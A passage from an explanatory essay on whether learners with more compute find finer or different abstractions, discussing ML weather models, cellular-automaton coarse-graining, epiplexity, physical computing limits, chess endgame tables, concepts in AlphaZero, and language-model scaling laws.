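Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its four-day forecast error fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather takes fewer inputs and uses a finer grid, which may explain part of the difference, but the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

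A follow-up supports this explanation. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state fixed and made small corrections to GraphCast's weights. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit alone cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast improved about as much as before.

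### Missing butterflies

The networks may also be easier to steer than the atmosphere, because tiny errors grow too slowly in them. Selz and Craig tested this in 2023 by starting forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON the differences grew explosively at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument. In Pangu-Weather they grew at nearly the same slow rate as large differences, and after three days the variance in the winds between forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

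*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast error growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor. Model size made little difference. Aurora, which has 1.3 billion adjustable parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, also failed to reproduce the effect. Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause.

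Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. If so, the networks are right to leave out the explosive growth. Detailed physics-based simulations contradict the suggestion, though they too are imperfect. The evidence for Vonich and Hakim's view would be much stronger if starting states chosen without knowledge of the future gave useful forecasts well beyond two weeks, but they do not yet know how to find such states.

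In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the training-data explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not show the explosive growth of small errors. Networks of the same design given every variable at every time step showed this growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

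Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its developers trained separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, the growth of small errors became more like that in physics-based models, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of this loss may occur simply because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast and adds a little error each time.

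Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies on large ones without the rapid error growth of the small eddies. Tracking more quantities can therefore make a learned forecast worse. It could not worsen an ideal learner's forecast, because such a learner could ignore the fast variables whenever they did not help. The networks in the toy experiment had to predict the fast variables at every step, and errors in those predictions spread to the slow variables.

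## Cellular automata and the value of skipping steps

A weather forecaster never has the exact state of the atmosphere, and her equations leave out whatever is smaller than a grid cell. A cellular automaton is an artificial world without either problem. An observer can know its rules and starting state exactly, so more data or better instruments would add nothing. If she still can't predict what will happen, she lacks compute.

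The elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns an outcome, black or white, to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studied them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

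Some rules have a shortcut that lets us find a later state without working out the steps in between. Under rule 15, every cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour at each step. After 48 steps the colour has flipped 48 times, so each cell has the colour that the cell 48 places to its left started with.

Other rules seem to have no shortcut. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find its state after a million steps than to run all million. He proposed from numerical experiments that most of the complicated-looking rules are irreducible, but this is harder to prove. The one clear case among the 256 rules is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can.

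Running every step doesn't always take long. The colour of one cell after t steps depends on at most 2t + 1 of the starting cells, and working it out takes about t² updates. An ordinary computer can do the 10¹² updates needed for a million steps in minutes, but looking twice as far ahead takes four times as much work.

### Searching for a coarser rule

An observer who wants only part of the picture may be able to avoid this work. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for coarser versions of all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, whose colour depended on the pattern in the block. They looked for a second automaton that would update the coarse cells once for every N steps of the original. For every starting row, running the original for N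 steps and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule once.

One of their examples is short enough to check by hand. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111; otherwise it becomes white. The resulting patterns look random. The coarse version replaces each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black.

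Suppose three adjacent cells are black. Five cells in the previous row determined their colours, and the first three, middle three and last three of those five must each have been 001, 100 or 111. If the first three were 001, the middle three would start with 01, which no permitted pattern does. If the first three were 100, the middle three would start with 00 and have to be 001, but then the last three would start with 01, which is also impossible. So the first three were 111. The middle three therefore started with 11, so they were also 111, and so were the last three.

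Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five, which came from seven, which came from nine. Nine black cells in a row also always shrink to seven, then five, then three. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now.

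Rule 128 has an easy shortcut. After k coarse steps, a block is black only if it and the k blocks on either side all started black, so an observer can compute the millionth step directly from the starting row. The result is usually uninformative, because almost every block is white by then. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. After ten coarse steps, the chance that a given block is black is 2⁻⁶³, or about one in 10¹⁹.

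The coarse rule also ignores details that have large effects on the cells. Replacing one pattern inside a white block with another can set off changes that spread indefinitely along the row without changing the coarse picture. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), the longer account of the project, Israeli and Goldenfeld contrast this with discarding details whose effects die out. Discarding only those details leaves an automaton as complicated as the original, so simplifying a complicated rule requires discarding some that matter at the lower level.

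### How many rules have a coarser version

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped twins. They did not know whether these 16 rules have no coarser version or the search had been too small. The number of useful ways to assign two colours to blocks of cells grows quickly with block size, from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven.

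Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search much faster by abandoning a partial assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They searched every block size up to seven on a laptop and found 56 new pairs in which one elementary rule is a coarser version of another. All of these pairs needed blocks of five or six cells. They still found no coarser version of the same 16 rules, but there is no proof that none exists. Extra compute led to coarser abstractions in this search because it allowed the researchers to try larger blocks.

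The figure of 240 includes some trivial successes. Under rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If a coarse cell is black only when its block reads 01010, then every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct but useless. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable once coarse-grained, which is true only in this trivial sense. The other coarse versions of rule 110 keep almost all the information. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could do without 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns, but this reduces the information in a block only from 12 bits to about 11.5.

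Rule 184 gives a more useful result. It is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an exact three-colour automaton. Its colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which are much the same categories that drivers use.

Surprisingly many rules have coarser versions. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules reduce to a two-colour rule. Applied to pairs of cells, each of the 256 rules is a four-colour automaton, yet only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata reduces in this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to regularities in the table of outcomes for large blocks, which is enormous but still comes from the original eight entries. As they put it, the rule does not contain enough information to be complex at large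 scales. Their numerical experiments support this explanation, but they have not proved it.

If the same holds for physics, which also seems to run on short local rules, then coarse levels of description should be common in the real world. But one automaton often has several such levels. Rule 146 reduces to rule 128 when its cells are grouped in blocks of three, and to an automaton with 62 colours when they are grouped in blocks of six. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid and the observer's interests determine which to use. This fits Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set, but not the stronger claim that different learners will choose the same ones.

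### Levels that predict themselves

*Software in the natural world* (2024) extends the idea of a valid coarse level beyond automata. A level is self-contained if, once you know its history, knowing the details underneath doesn't help you predict its future. Computer software is the model, since a programmer who knows a program's state can work out what it will do next without measuring the voltages in the chip, as long as the hardware works properly.

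The blocks of rule 146 are self-contained, because the pattern inside a white block never affects which blocks will be black later. A weather model's grid cells lack this property, because eddies too small for the grid to resolve eventually disturb the large-scale flow. If an observer only wants predictions about a self-contained level, she has no reason to study finer detail, even if she has a great deal of computing power. To predict individual cells of the automaton, she has to go back to the original rule.

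### When brute force becomes affordable

With enough compute, an observer can run the original rule and answer every question about the automaton. Her program would be short, since it would contain only the eight outcomes and an instruction to apply them repeatedly. An observer with less compute may need a longer program, with specific knowledge of the patterns the rule produces.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can find in data. Let X be the data and T the limit on running time. Each program P that runs within the limit gives a probability to every possible value of X. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

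|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is small if the program predicts well. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. The same data can divide differently into structure and randomness with a different T. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for any observer with a practical amount of compute.

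No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A network whose error keeps falling for a long time is learning a lot of structure. The researchers trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted the data perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had maximum entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, so the data had high epiplexity and some remaining randomness.

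Rule 30 is also one of the 16 rules with no known coarser version, so the two methods' results agree for this rule, but they differ for rule 54. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2004 paper lists only an empty reduction for rule 54, to an automaton in which every cell turns white. But rule 54 produces moving shapes called gliders, and a learner can make fairly good predictions from how they travel and collide. A search for exact coarse rules misses summaries that are only usually right, which include most everyday concepts.

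In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that generated the intermediate rows first. At small budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with compute, probably because they learned more kinds of glider and collision. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better. The best total description became much shorter and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and were running it.

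In this cellular automaton, more compute at first makes the abstractions finer, meaning that they track more kinds of object, and later makes them unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues consider the later stage uncommon. They expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

They support this with a calculation based on how a language model's error usually falls as its size and training data increase. While compute is scarce, epiplexity grows roughly as compute to the power 0.19, so ten times as much compute adds about 55%. For a fixed dataset, epiplexity eventually reaches a limit because there is no more structure in the data to learn. Ten times as much data would raise that limit about fivefold. This looks like the rate-distortion view with an upper limit, but epiplexity counts only bits. It does not distinguish between representing more quantities and representing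 the same ones more precisely, and it could rise whether or not people would recognise the quantities.

### More words for a bigger brain

Wolfram argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", aspects that an observer can predict without running every step. The black blocks of rule 146 are an example. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he suggests that brains work by exploiting these pockets and that concepts correspond to them. A bigger brain could hold more of them in mind and so have a more precise model of the world.

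Wolfram estimates that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words. He asks whether brain size sets this number, and whether a bigger brain might use millions. Some of the extra words would replace phrases, as technical jargon does now. Communication would be faster, but the words would take longer to learn and would make it harder to express slightly different meanings. Extra concepts might also help a brain control more things at once. For instance, people learned to fly helicopters but could not manage quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

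More concepts would not always be useful. People could already invent a word for every detailed pattern of clouds, but have no need to. Wolfram thinks the useful number of concepts depends on what a creature can sense and do, and doubts that we can know what that number is. He says today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", but it is unknown whether these are useful beyond their particular place in the network. Abstraction also keeps the number down, as when people reason about big cats instead of treating lions and tigers separately.

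The essay is speculative, and a count of words is a poor measure of how fine someone's concepts are. Picking one word out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. But 30,000 words can form 900 million two-word combinations, so a person can express a million distinctions by using phrases. A bigger vocabulary would mainly save time and working memory.

Wolfram takes a middle position on whether learners converge. Two brains of the same size might use different basic concepts, but if they live in similar environments, he expects people could translate between those concepts, as they do between languages. He is less confident about brains with different senses. For example, a creature that mainly perceived flowing fluids might have little use for the idea of an object.

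### The limits physics sets

Brute force can replace abstraction in a small automaton, but physical limits restrict how far it could go in the real world. Landauer's bound is the least energy needed to erase a bit. Bremermann's limit is the fastest rate at which a given mass can process information. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) estimates how much computation the universe can have performed so far.

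One test case is a simulation of ten days of the Earth's atmosphere that follows every molecule. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, which undergo about 10⁵⁹ collisions in ten days, after allowing for thinner air higher up. At 1,000 operations per collision, the simulation takes about 10⁶² operations. The table assumes each operation processes one bit and, for Landauer's bound, erases it.

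| Limit | Value | Main assumption | What the simulation would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, at room temperature | The computer erases bits as it works | The Sun's entire output for about 25 million years |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | All the computer's mass counts as energy available for processing | About 23,000 years on a one-kilogram computer |
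| Lloyd's estimate | 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits | The universe has computed as fast as quantum mechanics allows since it began | One part in 10⁵⁸ of the operations |

Landauer's bound is the most restrictive of the three in this case, but the easiest to avoid in principle, because a reversible computer need not erase bits. Lloyd's limit hardly matters here. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, from about 2007, estimates that all human-made computers had performed about 10³⁰ operations. The simulation would take 10³² times as many, and without exact starting positions it would still show only one way the weather might develop.

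Some much smaller tasks exceed Lloyd's limit. A row of 400 black or white cells has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible starting patterns. Running one is trivial, but the universe could not have run them all, even at one operation per pattern. Complete lists are possible only for very small worlds, such as chess endgames with a handful of pieces. Lloyd's figures are also the minimum for accurately simulating the whole universe, so a computer built from only part of the universe could not keep up with it.

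Any learner inside the world must therefore leave things out when it models the whole world, but the limits don't determine what it should leave out. Rule 146 has several valid coarse versions, and a limit on the number of operations would not by itself favour the one that people find easiest to understand. The limits are also so far above present computers that the "really huge hardware" Wentworth makes an exception for could be physically possible. A machine could be far too weak to follow the molecules of the air and still use abstractions too large for a human brain.

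## Chess endgame tables and the concepts of AlphaZero

In chess, as in a cellular automaton, the rules and the current position are known exactly. Computers have used brute force to work out the correct result of every endgame position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The rest of the game is far too large for this, so even the strongest program has to generalise from positions it has dealt with before.

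### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame table lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. A program fills in the table backwards. For a white king and queen against a black king, it starts with all the legal positions, of which there are about 40,000 if rotations and reflections of the board count as one. It marks those in which Black is in checkmate, then those from which White can move to a marked position. Next it marks the positions where every legal black move leads to a marked position, then those from which White can reach one of these. It repeats these last two steps until there are no new positions to mark, and the unmarked positions are draws. If a move captures a piece or promotes a pawn, the program looks up the new position in a table it has already finished.

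The calculation uses only the rules, with no estimate of what a queen is worth or whether a king is safe, but it needs a great deal of storage.

| Pieces | Positions | Growth from one fewer piece | Storage in a compact format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 207-fold | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 146-fold | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112-fold | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 (not yet complete) | 38,000 trillion | 90-fold | About 2,000 terabytes |

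Tables that also give the number of moves to checkmate are seven to eight times larger. They take up 7 gigabytes for five pieces, 1.2 terabytes for six and 140 terabytes for seven. The size grows this quickly because an extra piece can stand on any of about 60 empty squares and allows more combinations of pieces.

The compact files take up about a third of a bit per position, because neighbouring entries often have the same result. But this ratio is nearly the same for five, six and seven pieces, so compression hardly slows the tables' growth as pieces are added. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, about 10³⁰ times as many as the seven-piece table. At a third of a bit each, a complete table would need more bits than there are molecules in the Earth's atmosphere.

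Storing only selected positions makes limited storage go a little further. A partial eight-piece table from 2025 includes only positions with at least one pair of opposing pawns, about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions. Lichess, a chess website that uses the table, estimates that it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games.

### Wins without an explanation

In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which a rook and knight can beat two knights, but need 243 perfect moves to reach a winning capture or checkmate. In later tables, checkmate comes at move 262. With seven pieces, the longest forced win takes 549 moves. A chess writer who looked through Stiller's moves thought a grandmaster would do no better in such endings than a beginner.

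People can learn some of the shorter wins. A queen needs at most 35 moves to beat a rook, yet ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes strong players failing to win this endgame against a computer. Peter Leko, then 14 and later one of the world's best players, failed too. He worked out a method in his head that night and played flawlessly against the computer the next morning.

Tables have also corrected human theory. In 1851 two analysts proposed that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a particular defensive position. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. *A Database as a Second* recounts how Jan Timman used published computer analysis of this endgame to prepare before resuming an adjourned game against Jonathan Speelman in 1992, which he won. But it reports that such tables had otherwise hardly changed how grandmasters played.

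The table contains no abstraction, so Leko had to supply one. No one knows whether there is a method for the 549-move win that is short enough to remember.

Programs that generalise have become so good at endgames that access to a table improves the best ones' results only slightly. Tables are still useful for checking a program's moves. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used the three- and four-piece tables to measure how often Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type as AlphaZero, chose a wrong move.

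### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games.

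In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether AlphaZero's network contains human concepts. They used concepts that a programmer can write as a formula, such as the difference in the number of pawns or whether the king is in check. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 others themselves.

For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity at one layer. They chose the weights so that the sum matched the concept as closely as possible on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the match on 30,000 others. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training.

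Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became much easier to read. The accuracy of these readings usually rose over about the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also used concepts to predict the network's evaluation of a position. Material (the value of the pieces on each side) and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats became important only after about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

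Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought that the version after 32,000 training steps had a solid grasp of material, and that later versions mainly improved at judging which attacks on the king would succeed. His account agrees well with the probes.

These results support the natural abstraction view, because nothing in the training pushed the network towards human ideas. Chess is an easy test, though, because AlphaZero and human players share a goal as well as an environment, whereas Wentworth expects convergence even between learners with different goals. A successful probe also shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. For instance, Stockfish's measure of imbalance was readable in early layers but played almost no part in the network's evaluation.

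Separate training runs led to different choices where the game allows more than one good move. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high.

AlphaZero also narrowed its range of first moves as it trained, whereas human players widened theirs over the centuries. At first it gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, and by the end its choices were as varied as an even choice among seven. Between 1400 and 1800, human players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the late twentieth century, their choices were as varied as an even choice among three or four. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because the historical records come mostly from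 fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

### What the probes could not read

As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder again. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. We would expect this from rate-distortion reasoning if a better player redraws the boundaries of its concepts.

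More ordinary explanations are possible. Later layers may mainly select a move, in which case the material count could still be available in earlier layers. The probe also tests for Stockfish 8's particular formula, and a stronger player may have a better way to identify threats.

The two programs also divide the work between evaluation and search differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such exchanges because its search automatically looks further ahead when pieces are being captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict the rest. The content of a concept therefore depends partly on what the rest of the system can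 calculate.

McGrath and colleagues then looked for patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the network's activity as a sum of recurring patterns called factors. Some factors had a clear human meaning, but the researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

An unexplained factor could be a familiar idea that nobody has written as a formula, or several ideas that the method failed to separate, rather than an alien concept.

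### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and counted how many independent directions of activity each set produced. In layer 19, the grandmasters' games produced 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's produced 8,269, about 5% more. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, AlphaZero's games produced about 3% more.

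These counts suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but they don't measure how much the two sets overlap. The comparison uses only AlphaZero's network, so it could not detect a human concept that the network lacks.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer's activity, which together give any position a score. They extracted concepts in three steps:

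1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 rating points, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from its games in which the two versions preferred different moves, since these probably involve something learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that the search liked best and several sequences that it rated lower.
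3. They looked for the simplest weights that gave every position in the best sequence a higher score than the corresponding position in the others. "Simplest" here means the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of the weights to zero. For plans that avoid something, the best sequence has to score lower.

This produced many candidate concepts, including some that people already knew and some that fitted only a single position. The researchers then tested whether another network could learn them. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

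Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved the student on the concepts they illustrate as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. Some of this benefit was general, since students trained on a concept's examples also improved in randomly chosen positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the main directions of activity in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This test is fairly easy to pass because the concepts came from AlphaZero's games, and it removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

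### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with no labels or descriptions. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

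| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

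In a puzzle for one of the concepts the grandmasters were learning, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward to attack, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. Several moves later, White can give up a queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a bad trade, but here it leaves White better because the pawn has advanced. White would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

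Strong players know each part of this plan, but the combination was new. A grandmaster who studied the concept called an idea from another of its puzzles useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two afterward.

Schut and colleagues cannot say exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common, but they found that the concept was connected in the network with gaining space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Its training also rewarded sound play, whereas a human player may try to exploit an opponent who is tired or short of time.

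### How much the scores can support

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 extra puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the results also cannot show whether a larger gain came from a better student or an easier concept.

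A more serious problem is that the paper describes no control group. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange moves from AlphaZero may start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible because they already search for unusual ideas.

A control group could settle the matter. Some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's continuations in randomly chosen positions, and then everyone would take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with the student network but not with people.

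The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so their success rate is weak evidence about AlphaZero's concepts in general. The 97.6% of concepts that the test rejected included quirks of single positions and ideas that the student already had, so that figure doesn't estimate how many concepts are beyond human learning. The method would also have missed any concept that isn't approximately a weighted sum of the network's activity, and any plan that depends on several concepts at once.

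The student network was also the same size as its teacher and had only trained for less time, so its success doesn't show whether a learner with much less capacity could hold the same concept. Wentworth's exception was for abstractions too large to fit in a human brain, so it doesn't cover concepts that people can learn from a few puzzles. The study does show that some of the concepts AlphaZero acquired late in training can probably be taught to experts, who would be the obvious people to use such a network as a microscope in Olah's sense.

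### Later work in chess and Go

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with more players or a control group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study of a much larger group, in which Shin and colleagues found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. This happened outside the laboratory, so it is hard to tell how much the players gained from new concepts and how much from memorising the programs' moves.

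A good idea can also be useless to someone who cannot calculate the follow-up. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value because a person must find a precise sequence of best moves to benefit from it. Similarly, knowing that sacrifices like the queen sacrifice above exist helps a player only if she can also check whether the black pawn is on the right square and what happens next. An abstraction that suits a program with a deep search may therefore be of little use to a person, even one who understands it.

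AlphaZero's concepts came without descriptions, and later researchers have tried to put engines' ideas into words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested how well eight large language models could explain why an engine ranks one move above another. Their explanations often relied on surface features of the position instead of ideas that carried over to other positions. The paper proposes BinProp, a method that finds reusable concepts without further training and also works for Go, draughts and shogi.

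The paper evaluates a concept by how well it separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, and does not test whether the engine uses it. This is reasonable for coaching, because an explanation can help a player even if it has nothing to do with the engine's internal calculations, but it is not enough to show what the engine is doing.

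## Language models and the feature dictionaries used to read them

Language models are a better test than AlphaZero of whether a larger learner eventually runs out of structure to find. AlphaZero learned one small world with fixed rules, while a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text about almost everything.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, as the average number of bits needed to encode the actual next token using the model's probabilities. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The rest usually falls as the model grows. With plenty of training data, the loss is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and α is the scaling exponent. Researchers call this a scaling law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling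 Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, quote an exponent of about 0.076 for language models, which held as N grew by at least five orders of magnitude. At that rate, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the loss by about 16%.

### Cutting a surface into smaller cells

To explain the law, Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent quantity that matters to the prediction. A larger network divides this surface into smaller cells and fits a simple formula in each. If the cells have width s, about s^(−d) of them cover the surface, so N is proportional to s^(−d). A straight-line fit inside a cell misses by about s², which makes the squared error proportional to s⁴. Putting the two together gives

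reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

The same exponent applies to a language model's loss. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of parameters by 2^d, just as it multiplied the number of cells in the engineers' finite abstractions.

| Dimensions of the surface | Parameters needed to halve the cell width | Narrowing of cells from ten times the parameters | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the parameters |
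|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times as many | 44% | 90% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 21% | 60% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion times as many | 6% | 21% |
| 90 | 10²⁷ times as many | 3% | 10% |

On a surface with 40 dimensions, increasing the number of parameters tenfold makes the cells only about 6% narrower, but the reducible loss still falls by about 21%. Even a huge increase in parameters barely changes the resolution when the surface has many dimensions, which would also explain why scaling laws hold over such a wide range of sizes.

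Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on data whose dimension they could control. A "teacher" network with random weights took between 2 and 19 numbers as input, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activity and found it close to the predicted 4/α. The formula also fitted a simple image classifier well.

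The formula 4/α fitted language poorly. An exponent α of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension of a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. The theory allows for this, because the loss can fall faster than the formula predicts if the data has a helpful structure. For example, when a teacher's output was the sum of separate functions of separate inputs, the students learned each function independently, and the largest part alone determined the exponent. The dimension of language is also hard to determine. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, Sharma and Kaplan measured only about 7. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α instead, with an exponent from models that had more training data for their size, and gets 5.7. These estimates differ too much to serve as a count of the concepts in a language model.

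If the account is right, a larger model mainly tracks the same quantities more precisely. The measured dimension rose by only about 10% between the smallest student networks and the largest. Sharma and Kaplan mention one way new quantities could appear later: the surface might be shaped like a pancake, so thin that only a very large network would gain anything by dividing its thickness. As in the gapped world, the faint components would become worth tracking only after the large ones are very precise.

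Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the same reasoning to training data. More examples lie closer together on the surface, so a network has shorter gaps to fill between them. They call this resolution-limited scaling, and it requires that the other resource, here model size, be plentiful. If the model is small and data is abundant, more data only brings the model closer to the best that its size allows, and the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples.

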